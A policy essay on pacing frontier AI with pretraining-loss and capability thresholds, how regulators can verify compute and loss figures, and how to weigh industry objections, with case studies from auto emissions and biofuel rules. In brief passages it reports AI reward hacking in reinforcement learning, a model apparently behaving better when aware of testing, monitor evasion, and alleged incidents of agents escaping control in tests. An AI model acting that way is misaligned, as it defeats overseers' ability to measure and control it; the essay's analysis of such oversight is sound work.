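Kaplan made the disclosure while responding to a different proposal. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested that developers pace themselves by pretraining loss, which tracks what a model has learned rather than how much computation was used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should adopt perplexity as a shared measure, and published OpenAI's scores as a first step. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

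Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how engineers calculate the score. They give the model a text it has not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first correct token. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.904, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens was about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, or about 48%. These small differences in score accompany large changes in what the models can do.

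*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a two-part proposal from Pachocki. He expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be, and he wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone used them. He also proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

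This was an industry proposal, so a developer that crossed a common limit would break a promise to its competitors and the public, but no regulator could fine it for that alone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki didn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed the limit.

A developer can't avoid a loss threshold simply by becoming more efficient, as it could with a compute threshold, because loss falls with better methods as well as with more chips. Loss also gives an earlier warning than tests of a finished model, because engineers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But a legal duty that had to start before training would be harder to attach to loss, because a company can plan a run's compute almost exactly but can only forecast its loss.

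### Kaplan's three objections

In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it.

His best-supported objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures he used. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch that combines many benchmarks. Higher scores mean greater capability.

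| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The loss figures for the OpenAI models are OpenAI's own, so Anthropic can't have picked a convenient way of measuring them. The objection is weaker as an answer to Pachocki, who had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and had listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Larsen and colleagues think the objection shows only that a loss limit would be incomplete. They also suspect that further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI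 researchers, which would make that gap large.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their pretraining loss look worse, since customers don't choose products by that measure. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, train toward an additional goal, or leave the test data in an unfamiliar format, and still finish with an equally good product. To look worse on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could more easily catch a lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks like this by reading the training code and by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden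 ability. They are less sure about honest design changes that might raise the measured loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

The last objection is Kaplan's forecast that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points instead of doing the task. As evidence, Kaplan published misbehavior scores from automated audits of four models that went through later training at about the same time. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

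With only four models, this exact order would occur one time in 24 even if size had no effect. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because of the audit, and Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepted this but thought that the monitoring models would improve too. Anthropic's conduct fits neither position neatly. On November 30, four days before Kaplan's article, its chief executive announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so the company evidently sees some value in slowing pretraining, at least for a while.

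Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. On the published figures, a limit based on the index would affect Anthropic first, since its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. This makes his preference for the index only a little more credible, because Anthropic calculates the index and tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one.

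### METR's reanalysis of OpenAI's models

Two days after Pachocki's article, METR examined the scores of the 13 models that OpenAI had included. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 after it, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports a plausible range of four to ten times, and adds that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

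At the earlier rate, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose by about 2% a year in relative terms. At the later rate it would rise by about 17%. This greatly affects Pachocki's window. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would need about one and a half years at the old rate to reach 0.70 and two and a half years to reach 0.68. At the new rate it would need about two and a half months and four months. This extrapolation uses less than a year of data and could easily be wrong, but it explains why Pachocki wanted an agreement soon.

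The acceleration could also be partly an effect of the measurement. OpenAI tested every model on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the scores may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact. If a company added more code to its training data, this score would improve faster than its models' general ability, which might account for some of the gap between the loss and the capability index.

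Raschka wanted the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That version would also be more useful to legislators, since the published chart can't show whether loss fell because OpenAI used more compute or because it found better methods. If better methods caused most of the drop, a compute threshold will go out of date quickly.

### Why the two companies' losses do not compare

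Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for its strongest internal model. OpenAI's recent figures are above 0.7. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. If they were, Claude 1 would be far ahead of OpenAI's recent models, which is absurd. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

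One source of the trouble is that companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole passage add up to 120 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 180, their averages per token are 0.92 and 0.67. A rule that stopped any model averaging below 0.70 would stop the second company and permit the first, although their models are equally good.

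Engineers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokens. They would also need to test on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. That body would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly good score. It would also have to test models as they came out of pretraining, and companies seldom let anyone use those. Until somebody does this, outsiders can't check the scores that companies report. They also can't tell how similar the two sets of test data are, or how much compute went into any of the models on either chart.

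### Voluntary disclosure

An official can wait for companies to volunteer figures like these, rely on statements that carry legal liability, or compel companies to hand them over.

Voluntary disclosure can be fast. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, and said he was responding in kind. This fits the theoretical finding that one party's disclosure sometimes encourages another's. Companies may also disclose figures that no law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research the company's models do, how well it oversees them and how it divides its compute among uses. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

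The drawback is that the company picks the figure, the definition and the date. It can say "most" without naming the exceptions, and it can stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general had served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If the allegation is right, someone who relied on public statements would have known about at most a third of the incidents. No court has ruled on it, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the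 Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the state was singling it out for a challenge every major lab faces.

### Statements that carry legal liability

A company is more careful when a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. Under US securities law, investors can sue over materially false statements that affect share prices. The rules are strictest for the document a company files when it first sells shares to the public, because the company can be liable for a serious error there even if nobody meant to deceive. An official can give a technical figure in such a filing more weight than the same figure in a blog post.

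Securities laws protect investors, so a figure matters under them only if a reasonable investor would care about it. Investors may care a great deal about total spending on chips but very little about whether one model used 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A company can usually leave the operation count out of a filing, as long as the omission doesn't make something else in the filing misleading.

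SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their safety frameworks either. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a large developer, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

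The ban probably doesn't cover a false compute figure. A company that wrongly reported a model as below 10^26 might argue that its statement was about arithmetic, not catastrophic risk, and that the ban concerns frontier models, which this wasn't as far as it knew. Legislators could fix this by requiring a responsible officer to sign a statement of each large model's total compute and by making a false total a violation in itself. The statement should list compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, since the laws count them differently.

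General consumer law can cover some of what SB 53 misses. In the OpenAI case, California calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court may take years to decide whether to accept that theory, and by then a compute figure would be mainly of historical interest.

### Compulsion under the AI Act

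The Commission has the most direct powers to check these figures. The AI Act requires providers to record the compute they used for training, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand that record and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

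Under the Act, the Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge whether the AI Office will ask for the right records, or whether companies will contest its requests in court.

The AI Office may be able to demand a compute figure without being able to verify it, but it can test the figure roughly by also asking for the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. If a provider reports 200 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens and a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives more than twice that total, and the AI Office can ask the provider to explain the difference. Providers report the total number of parameters on the code of practice's documentation form, so the AI Office would have to request the active number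 separately for a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

A stronger check would use the logs from the chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing work that records each job's chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose. They designed it to verify how companies divide their compute between research and other uses, but adding up the entries by model would also give the chip-hours for each training run. An auditor could then compare the sum with the number of chips the company owns or rents. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but they argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. Nobody has shown that on a real company's systems, but even an error of 20% would be far smaller than Nesov's fourfold revision.

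US officials have fewer such powers. California used a subpoena because it was investigating a possible violation, and it couldn't have demanded the same records to decide where to set a threshold. An expert-advised report released on November 18 recommends that the state require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Reviewers with that access could routinely check compute figures, but the legislature would first have to turn the recommendation into law.

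### Confidential review

Companies often respond to requests for private figures by calling them trade secrets. Confidential review addresses much of this objection, because the company shows the figures to a reviewer who may not share them, and the public learns only the conclusion. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

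A threshold suits this arrangement because the reviewer only has to report whether a model used more than 10^26 operations, which reveals very little about how the developer trained it. If the developer still objects, it has to argue that the reviewer will leak the figure or misunderstand it. Those are reasonable worries, but the developer can name the precautions that would satisfy it.

This kind of checking works less well for broader questions. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It said its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put that evidence together, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

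A company's reason for keeping a figure secret can also lapse quickly. Mowshowitz quotes a guess by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had no inside information, that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures. Anthropic voluntarily published its loss curve in early December, within a month of that report, once a rival had done the same. If Calvin was right, Anthropic had treated those figures as too sensitive for the public in early November. A law could therefore give each redaction an end date and require the company to justify any extension.

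Legislators who want to choose a threshold need figures from several companies, not a yes or no about one model. A reviewer could collect each model's total in confidence and publish how many models fell into each band, for example from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations, without naming them. But only five or six companies are at the frontier, so each could subtract its own models from the counts and learn something about the others' models. Wider bands and a six-month delay would reduce that risk while still showing legislators whether the models they most want to cover are mostly above or below 10^26.

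## Deciding on a rule when the objection remains uncertain

An official may question rival developers, commission an experiment and read the objecting company's private figures, and still not know whether the objection is true when the committee has to vote. The official then has to compare the mistake of imposing a defective rule with the mistake of dropping a sound one because of a false objection.

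Let p be the probability that the objection is true, a the loss from imposing the rule if it is true, and b the loss from dropping the rule if it is false. Imposing the rule has an expected loss of p × a, and dropping it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × b. Dropping is better if its expected loss is smaller:

(1 − p) × b < p × a, or equivalently p > b/(a + b)

Suppose the official puts a at 40 and b at 60, in any unit. The official should then drop the rule only if p is above 60/100, or 0.60. In the earlier worked example, a company's bare assertion left p at 0.40, while detailed staff logs raised it to 0.81. At 0.40, the expected loss is 16 from imposing the rule and 36 from dropping it, so the official should impose it. At 0.81, the losses are 32.4 and 11.4, so the official should drop it.

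Only the ratio of a to b matters, so nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe to use the formula.

| a (imposing a defective rule) | b (dropping a sound rule) | Drop the rule only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 |

The well-evidenced objection fails with the values in the top row, and even the bare assertion succeeds with those in the bottom row. Two legislators can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still vote differently. If each writes down a and b, they can see whether they disagree about AI models or about which mistake they fear more.

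Both losses depend on how long a mistake would last. If legislators would notice and fix a defective reporting duty within a year, a should include only a year of wasted work. If they could pass a dropped rule in the next session, b should include only the harm from waiting, though that could still be very large if a disaster happened in the meantime. Companies tend to describe a defective rule as permanent, and advocates often describe a dropped rule the same way.

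### When amending is better

Legislators can usually also amend a rule, because most objections concern one clause or one date. Suppose a one-year delay would lose 10 if the objection is true, because a year is not quite enough, and 15 if it is false, because the public is unprotected for that year. At p = 0.40, the delay's expected loss is 13, which is better than imposing the rule unchanged (16). At p = 0.81, it is 10.95, slightly better than dropping the rule (11.4). With these numbers, the delay is the best choice when p is between about 0.33 and 0.82.

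Some compromises are never the best choice, whatever the value of p. For example, an amendment that removed most of a rule's benefit but kept most of its paperwork might lose 25 if the objection is true and 35 if it is false. An amendment is worth considering only if its loss when the objection is true, divided by a, plus its loss when the objection is false, divided by b, is less than 1. The total is 10/40 + 15/60, or 0.5, for the delay and 25/40 + 35/60, or about 1.2, for the amendment that keeps most of the paperwork.

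### The carmakers and the 1975 emission limits

In December 1970 the US Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than it had allowed 1970 models to emit. Congress meant to force carmakers to invent new technology, but it let them apply for a one-year suspension. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a suspension only if the suspension was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to meet the standards, the company had established that effective technology was not available in time, and neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated otherwise.

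Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in spring 1972, and the EPA held public hearings that April. It subpoenaed data from eight more vehicle manufacturers and from companies that made catalysts and other control devices, which had an interest in showing that their products worked. Outside information was scarce. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a consent decree had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969. The Justice Department had accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to delay that research.

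The data covered 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to comply. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the applications anyway. His staff had taken emissions measured at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by a factor for deterioration, and adjusted the results for things like lead in the fuel and a replacement catalyst. They predicted that the three big American companies could comply.

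When the companies sued, the D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) according to who held the relevant knowledge. The companies had to produce their test data and show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable. The judges thought the tests on actual cars showed this. Because the EPA had devised its own method of prediction, it then had to show that the method was reliable.

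For Ford, the EPA had predicted that emissions would fall by nearly a fifth as the cars aged, while the Academy had assumed they would rise by a factor of 2.5. General Motors had not tested cars with the catalyst that the EPA preferred, so the agency combined emissions from GM engines with the efficiency of catalysts tested mainly on Fords. The prediction relied on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car, and the EPA did not estimate its margin of error.

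The judges also compared the two possible mistakes. A needless one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing the delay could endanger jobs across the economy, and might even increase pollution if the new cars drove so badly that people kept their old ones.

George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearing that wrongly refusing a delay would be easier to fix than wrongly granting one. The agency could relax a limit that nobody could meet, but it probably couldn't restore a limit after companies had relied on its suspension. The court answered that late relaxation would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If GM failed and the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would already have tooled up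 to make cleaner cars that drove worse than its rivals'. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was the greater risk. In the formula, a was larger than b, so a delay could be justified even if p was somewhat below 0.50. The judges stressed that this reasoning applied to one year and did not support further delays.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before the agency decided. An official who plans to reject a developer's objection can do something similar by sending the company's engineers a draft of the reasoning.

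The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider instead of ordering a suspension, and pointed out that the agency could attach interim limits to any delay. On April 11, 1973, Ruckelshaus granted a one-year delay with interim limits. According to *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973), all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

The carmakers had also made more specific predictions. Time magazine reported their engineers' claims that catalysts would often fail well before 50,000 miles and that the cars would burn excessive fuel. Company officials warned that fitting catalysts to every new car in one year could shut down plants. Some of these predictions soon looked wrong. According to a 1975 text in the Congressional Record, General Motors had called catalysts on its 1975 models out of the question but had since fitted them to 85% of its cars. The cars easily met the interim limits. They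 also used less fuel, because engineers could tune the engines for efficiency and let the catalyst clean the exhaust.

But the interim limits were looser than the original ones, so this success doesn't prove that the big companies could have met the original limits in 1975. They were wrong about catalysts, but they may have been right that 1975 was too soon. Over a longer period, the technology cut emissions far more than Congress had asked. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) says that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, and credits the catalytic converter.

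### The biofuel that nobody made

The oil industry had a better case against a later American rule. In 2007 Congress set rising yearly quotas for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plants such as switchgrass and from farm waste. Refiners and importers had to buy the quota or pay fines, although no one was yet making the fuel on a commercial scale. To allow for shortfalls, Congress required the EPA to forecast the next year's production each year, starting from an estimate by the Energy Information Administration. If the forecast was below the quota, the EPA had to cut the quota to match.

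| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quota (in ethanol-equivalent gallons) | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Energy Information Administration's forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | Not given in the ruling |

The oil industry's trade association sued over the 2012 figure. The EPA had said openly that it wanted its forecast to promote growth in the industry. The D.C. Circuit held in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) that the law required a forecast that took "neutral aim at accuracy." It added that a forecasting method can look more arbitrary the longer an agency uses it, because its failures accumulate. The association's other main argument was that the EPA should also have cut the quota for a wider class of biofuels. The court rejected it because imported sugarcane ethanol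 and biodiesel could plausibly fill the gap. The EPA later agreed to reconsider its 2013 cellulosic quota as well.

The overoptimistic figures came largely from the owners of the biofuel plants, who gained from high quotas. The court accepted that the EPA had to use the owners' statements but expected it to treat them with caution. Officials should be just as cautious about claims from supporters of an AI rule, such as an auditing firm's promise to have enough staff by next year.

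The judges also explained why they had upheld other rules that demanded future technology. In those cases the government put pressure on companies that had the expertise to respond. The court summarized the cellulosic fuel policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were the refiners, who couldn't make cellulosic fuel work however large the fine.

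Whether pressure helps a developer comply with an AI rule depends partly on who has to do the work. If a rule requires a developer to be able to shut down models on its own computers, its engineers have to make that possible, so "we can't do this yet" may be a good reason to push them. A duty to hire a competent independent auditor depends partly on other people building an auditing industry. When a developer says it can't find an auditor, the official should check how many exist before assuming that pressure will help.

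### How accurate cost predictions have been

Two cases can't show how often such objections are right. Research comparing the predicted costs of rules with their later costs is better evidence. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) made this comparison for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. For the rest, the estimate was roughly right or the data did not allow a judgment.

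This pattern largely disappears for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, so it is weaker evidence for ignoring complaints about cost than it sounds. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of unit costs were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were often lower than estimated because the rules achieved less than regulators expected. OSHA's coke oven standard, for example, cost the steel industry far less than predicted, largely because companies didn't fully comply.

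Innovation explains many of the other overestimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, describes how plastics makers commercialized a new process within a year of a rule on vinyl chloride, and their direct costs were 20% to 25% of the forecast. Agencies also sometimes predict a maximum cost to be safe in court, or soften a rule without updating the estimate. Companies complain when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to correct one that is too high.

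If a company says that complying with a rule now would be ruinously expensive, persuades regulators to wait, and uses the time to find a cheaper method, the lower eventual cost doesn't show that its original estimate was wrong.

The sample was also far from random, because the researchers could use only rules that someone had studied afterward. Experts suggested several famous examples that had no detailed data. Eight of the 25 rules in the earlier version used economic incentives such as tradable permits, a far larger share than among rules in general. Regulators had overestimated costs for seven of those eight.

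More importantly for judging objections, these predictions came from regulators, not companies. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviews studies of both. A 1980 study for the EPA found that industry had overestimated capital costs for four of five rules, and the EPA for three. Hart Hodges found in 1997 that industry predictions were too high for all 12 rules he examined, and more than double the later cost for 11. But Harrington and colleagues point out that related work by Hodges and Eban Goodstein sometimes compared an early forecast with a later one instead of an actual cost.

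Later reviews weakened the case that regulators' own cost predictions tend to be too high. A 2005 review by the US Office of Management and Budget could compare predicted and actual costs for 40 rules. Predictions were too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12. Simpson argued that averaging the ratio of predicted to actual costs is misleading. If a rule has an equal chance of costing 50 or 150, the best prediction is 100. Yet the ratio will be 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half, for an average of 1.33. Using a statistical test that avoids this problem, he found no clear bias across 18 rules, but individual predictions ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

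*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that only a few provided evidence on a rule's total cost. The clearest result was that, for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had expected.

### Using this record for AI

None of these studies covers an AI rule, and because they measure cost, they are more useful for estimating a than p. If an official decides that developers' cost estimates are probably double the true cost and cuts a from 40 to 20, the official should drop the rule only if p exceeds 0.75 instead of 0.60. But if the rule will also prevent only half as much harm as its supporters expect, b falls from 60 to 30 and the threshold returns to 0.60. An official who corrects the industry's figures but not the advocates' will impose too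 many rules.

Compliance costs may be more likely to fall in AI than in pollution control, because models can already do much of the work of drafting documents and running tests, and they are improving quickly. But regulators can measure exhaust emissions, while nobody can directly observe how much a safety framework reduced the chance of a catastrophe. AI methods also change so fast that a rule may become obsolete before anyone measures its costs. It seems reasonable to treat a developer's first cost estimate as probably too high, without cutting it by a fixed percentage. The record is almost no help in judging an objection that a rule would be dangerous, such as the providers' claim about giving evaluators access to model weights.

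### Rules that can survive a mistake

Legislators can also reduce a and b by writing rules that work tolerably well even if someone has misjudged the facts. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting companies choose how to comply and providing escape hatches in case costs are much higher than expected. Each of these designs has drawbacks.

**Phase-in dates** give companies time to build what they lack. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and the EU gave models already on the market until August 2027. The public has less protection in the meantime, and companies can use the time to lobby for another extension. Developers can also release several generations of models in two years. An interim duty helps, as it did with cars. For example, a state that delays audits could require developers to publish their own yearly compliance reviews until the audits begin.

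A company seeking a **waiver** must prove that it needs relief. The EU code excuses a provider from outside evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In *International Harvester*, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a limited exception makes it easier to apply a rule firmly to everyone else. But an agency needs skilled staff to judge applications, and companies that didn't prepare may gain an advantage over those that did. A waiver should therefore expire on a fixed date and require the company to comply as far as it can until then.

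**Outcome standards** set a goal and let companies choose the means. When the EPA limited hazardous air pollutants from car painting, it expected plants to install control equipment. The agency's working paper *Retrospective Evaluation of the Costs* found that the plants in its sample changed their coatings instead. The EU code similarly accepts other security measures for model weights if they achieve the same objectives.

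An outcome standard works only if someone can measure the outcome, and companies may meet it without solving the underlying problem. Employers met OSHA's lead standard mainly with protective gear and hygiene, and lead levels in the air at their plants stayed very high. A developer could likewise meet a limit on harmful outputs by adding a filter, leaving the dangerous ability in a model that someone might steal. Outcome standards are probably better suited to security, where testers can try to break in, than to preventing catastrophes in general.

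**Thresholds that an agency can revise** help when the technology changes faster than legislators can amend the law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, while California's technology department can only recommend a change to legislators. But revisable thresholds leave companies less certain which duties will apply to the models they are planning, and each revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the number. An agency may also use the power for its own purposes, as the EPA did with its biofuel forecasts. Legislators can limit this by stating what the threshold is meant to identify and requiring the agency to publish its evidence.

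**Scheduled reviews** require someone to check whether a rule worked. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, but that won't show whether incident reports helped anyone. Fraas and colleagues recommend that, when agencies adopt a rule, they choose the outcomes, methods and data for evaluating it later, because otherwise the necessary records may not exist. Collecting those records takes money, and agencies have little incentive to discover their own mistakes. Legislators can make a review harder to ignore by letting the rule expire unless they renew it. Opponents would then only have to block renewal to end the rule, which is a serious risk if the rule is meant to prevent rare disasters.

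### Keeping score

A committee can also learn from its current disputes. When a company objects, the committee can restate the objection as a prediction with a date, a measurable result and a probability, and ask the company to confirm the wording. It should record predictions from the rule's supporters and its own staff in the same way.

| Objection | Possible prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
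| There are too few competent auditors | By July 2029, at least one developer will have missed its first Illinois audit because it could not hire a qualified auditor | State records; auditors' replies to the developer |
| Reports within 72 hours distract engineers | Companies will take longer to contain comparable incidents in the first year of New York's rule than in the year before | Incident logs, which an outsider reviews in confidence |
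| Evaluations every 120 days delay releases | If the Massachusetts bill passes, a developer will postpone a release in 2027 because of an evaluation | Internal release schedules from before and after the law |

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such predictions. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A company that gave a probability of 0.90 to something that didn't happen would score 0.81, while an official who gave it 0.40 would score 0.16.

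Exaggerating worsens a company's expected score. If the company believes the probability is 0.70 and says so, its expected score is 0.21. If it says 0.90 to impress the committee, its expected score rises to 0.25. The worse score matters only if the committee will look at the scores before it next relies on the company.

Many predictions will never get a fair test. Legislators may drop or change the rule, as the EPA did when it replaced the original 1975 limits. The committee should count those predictions for neither side and look for another state that kept the disputed duty. It should also decide in advance who will judge the results, since both sides will have reasons to reinterpret them.

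After some years, the committee could replace one of the guesses in its original calculation. The company's unsupported objection raised the probability that the rule was unworkable to only 0.40 because the official guessed that the company would object to 60% of workable duties. Suppose the record shows that it objected to just six of the 20 duties that later proved workable, or 30%. Its next unsupported objection would then raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.58, just short of the 0.60 needed to justify dropping the rule. Twenty duties is a small sample, and the company's staff and interests may have changed, but the official would have some evidence to use instead of a guess.
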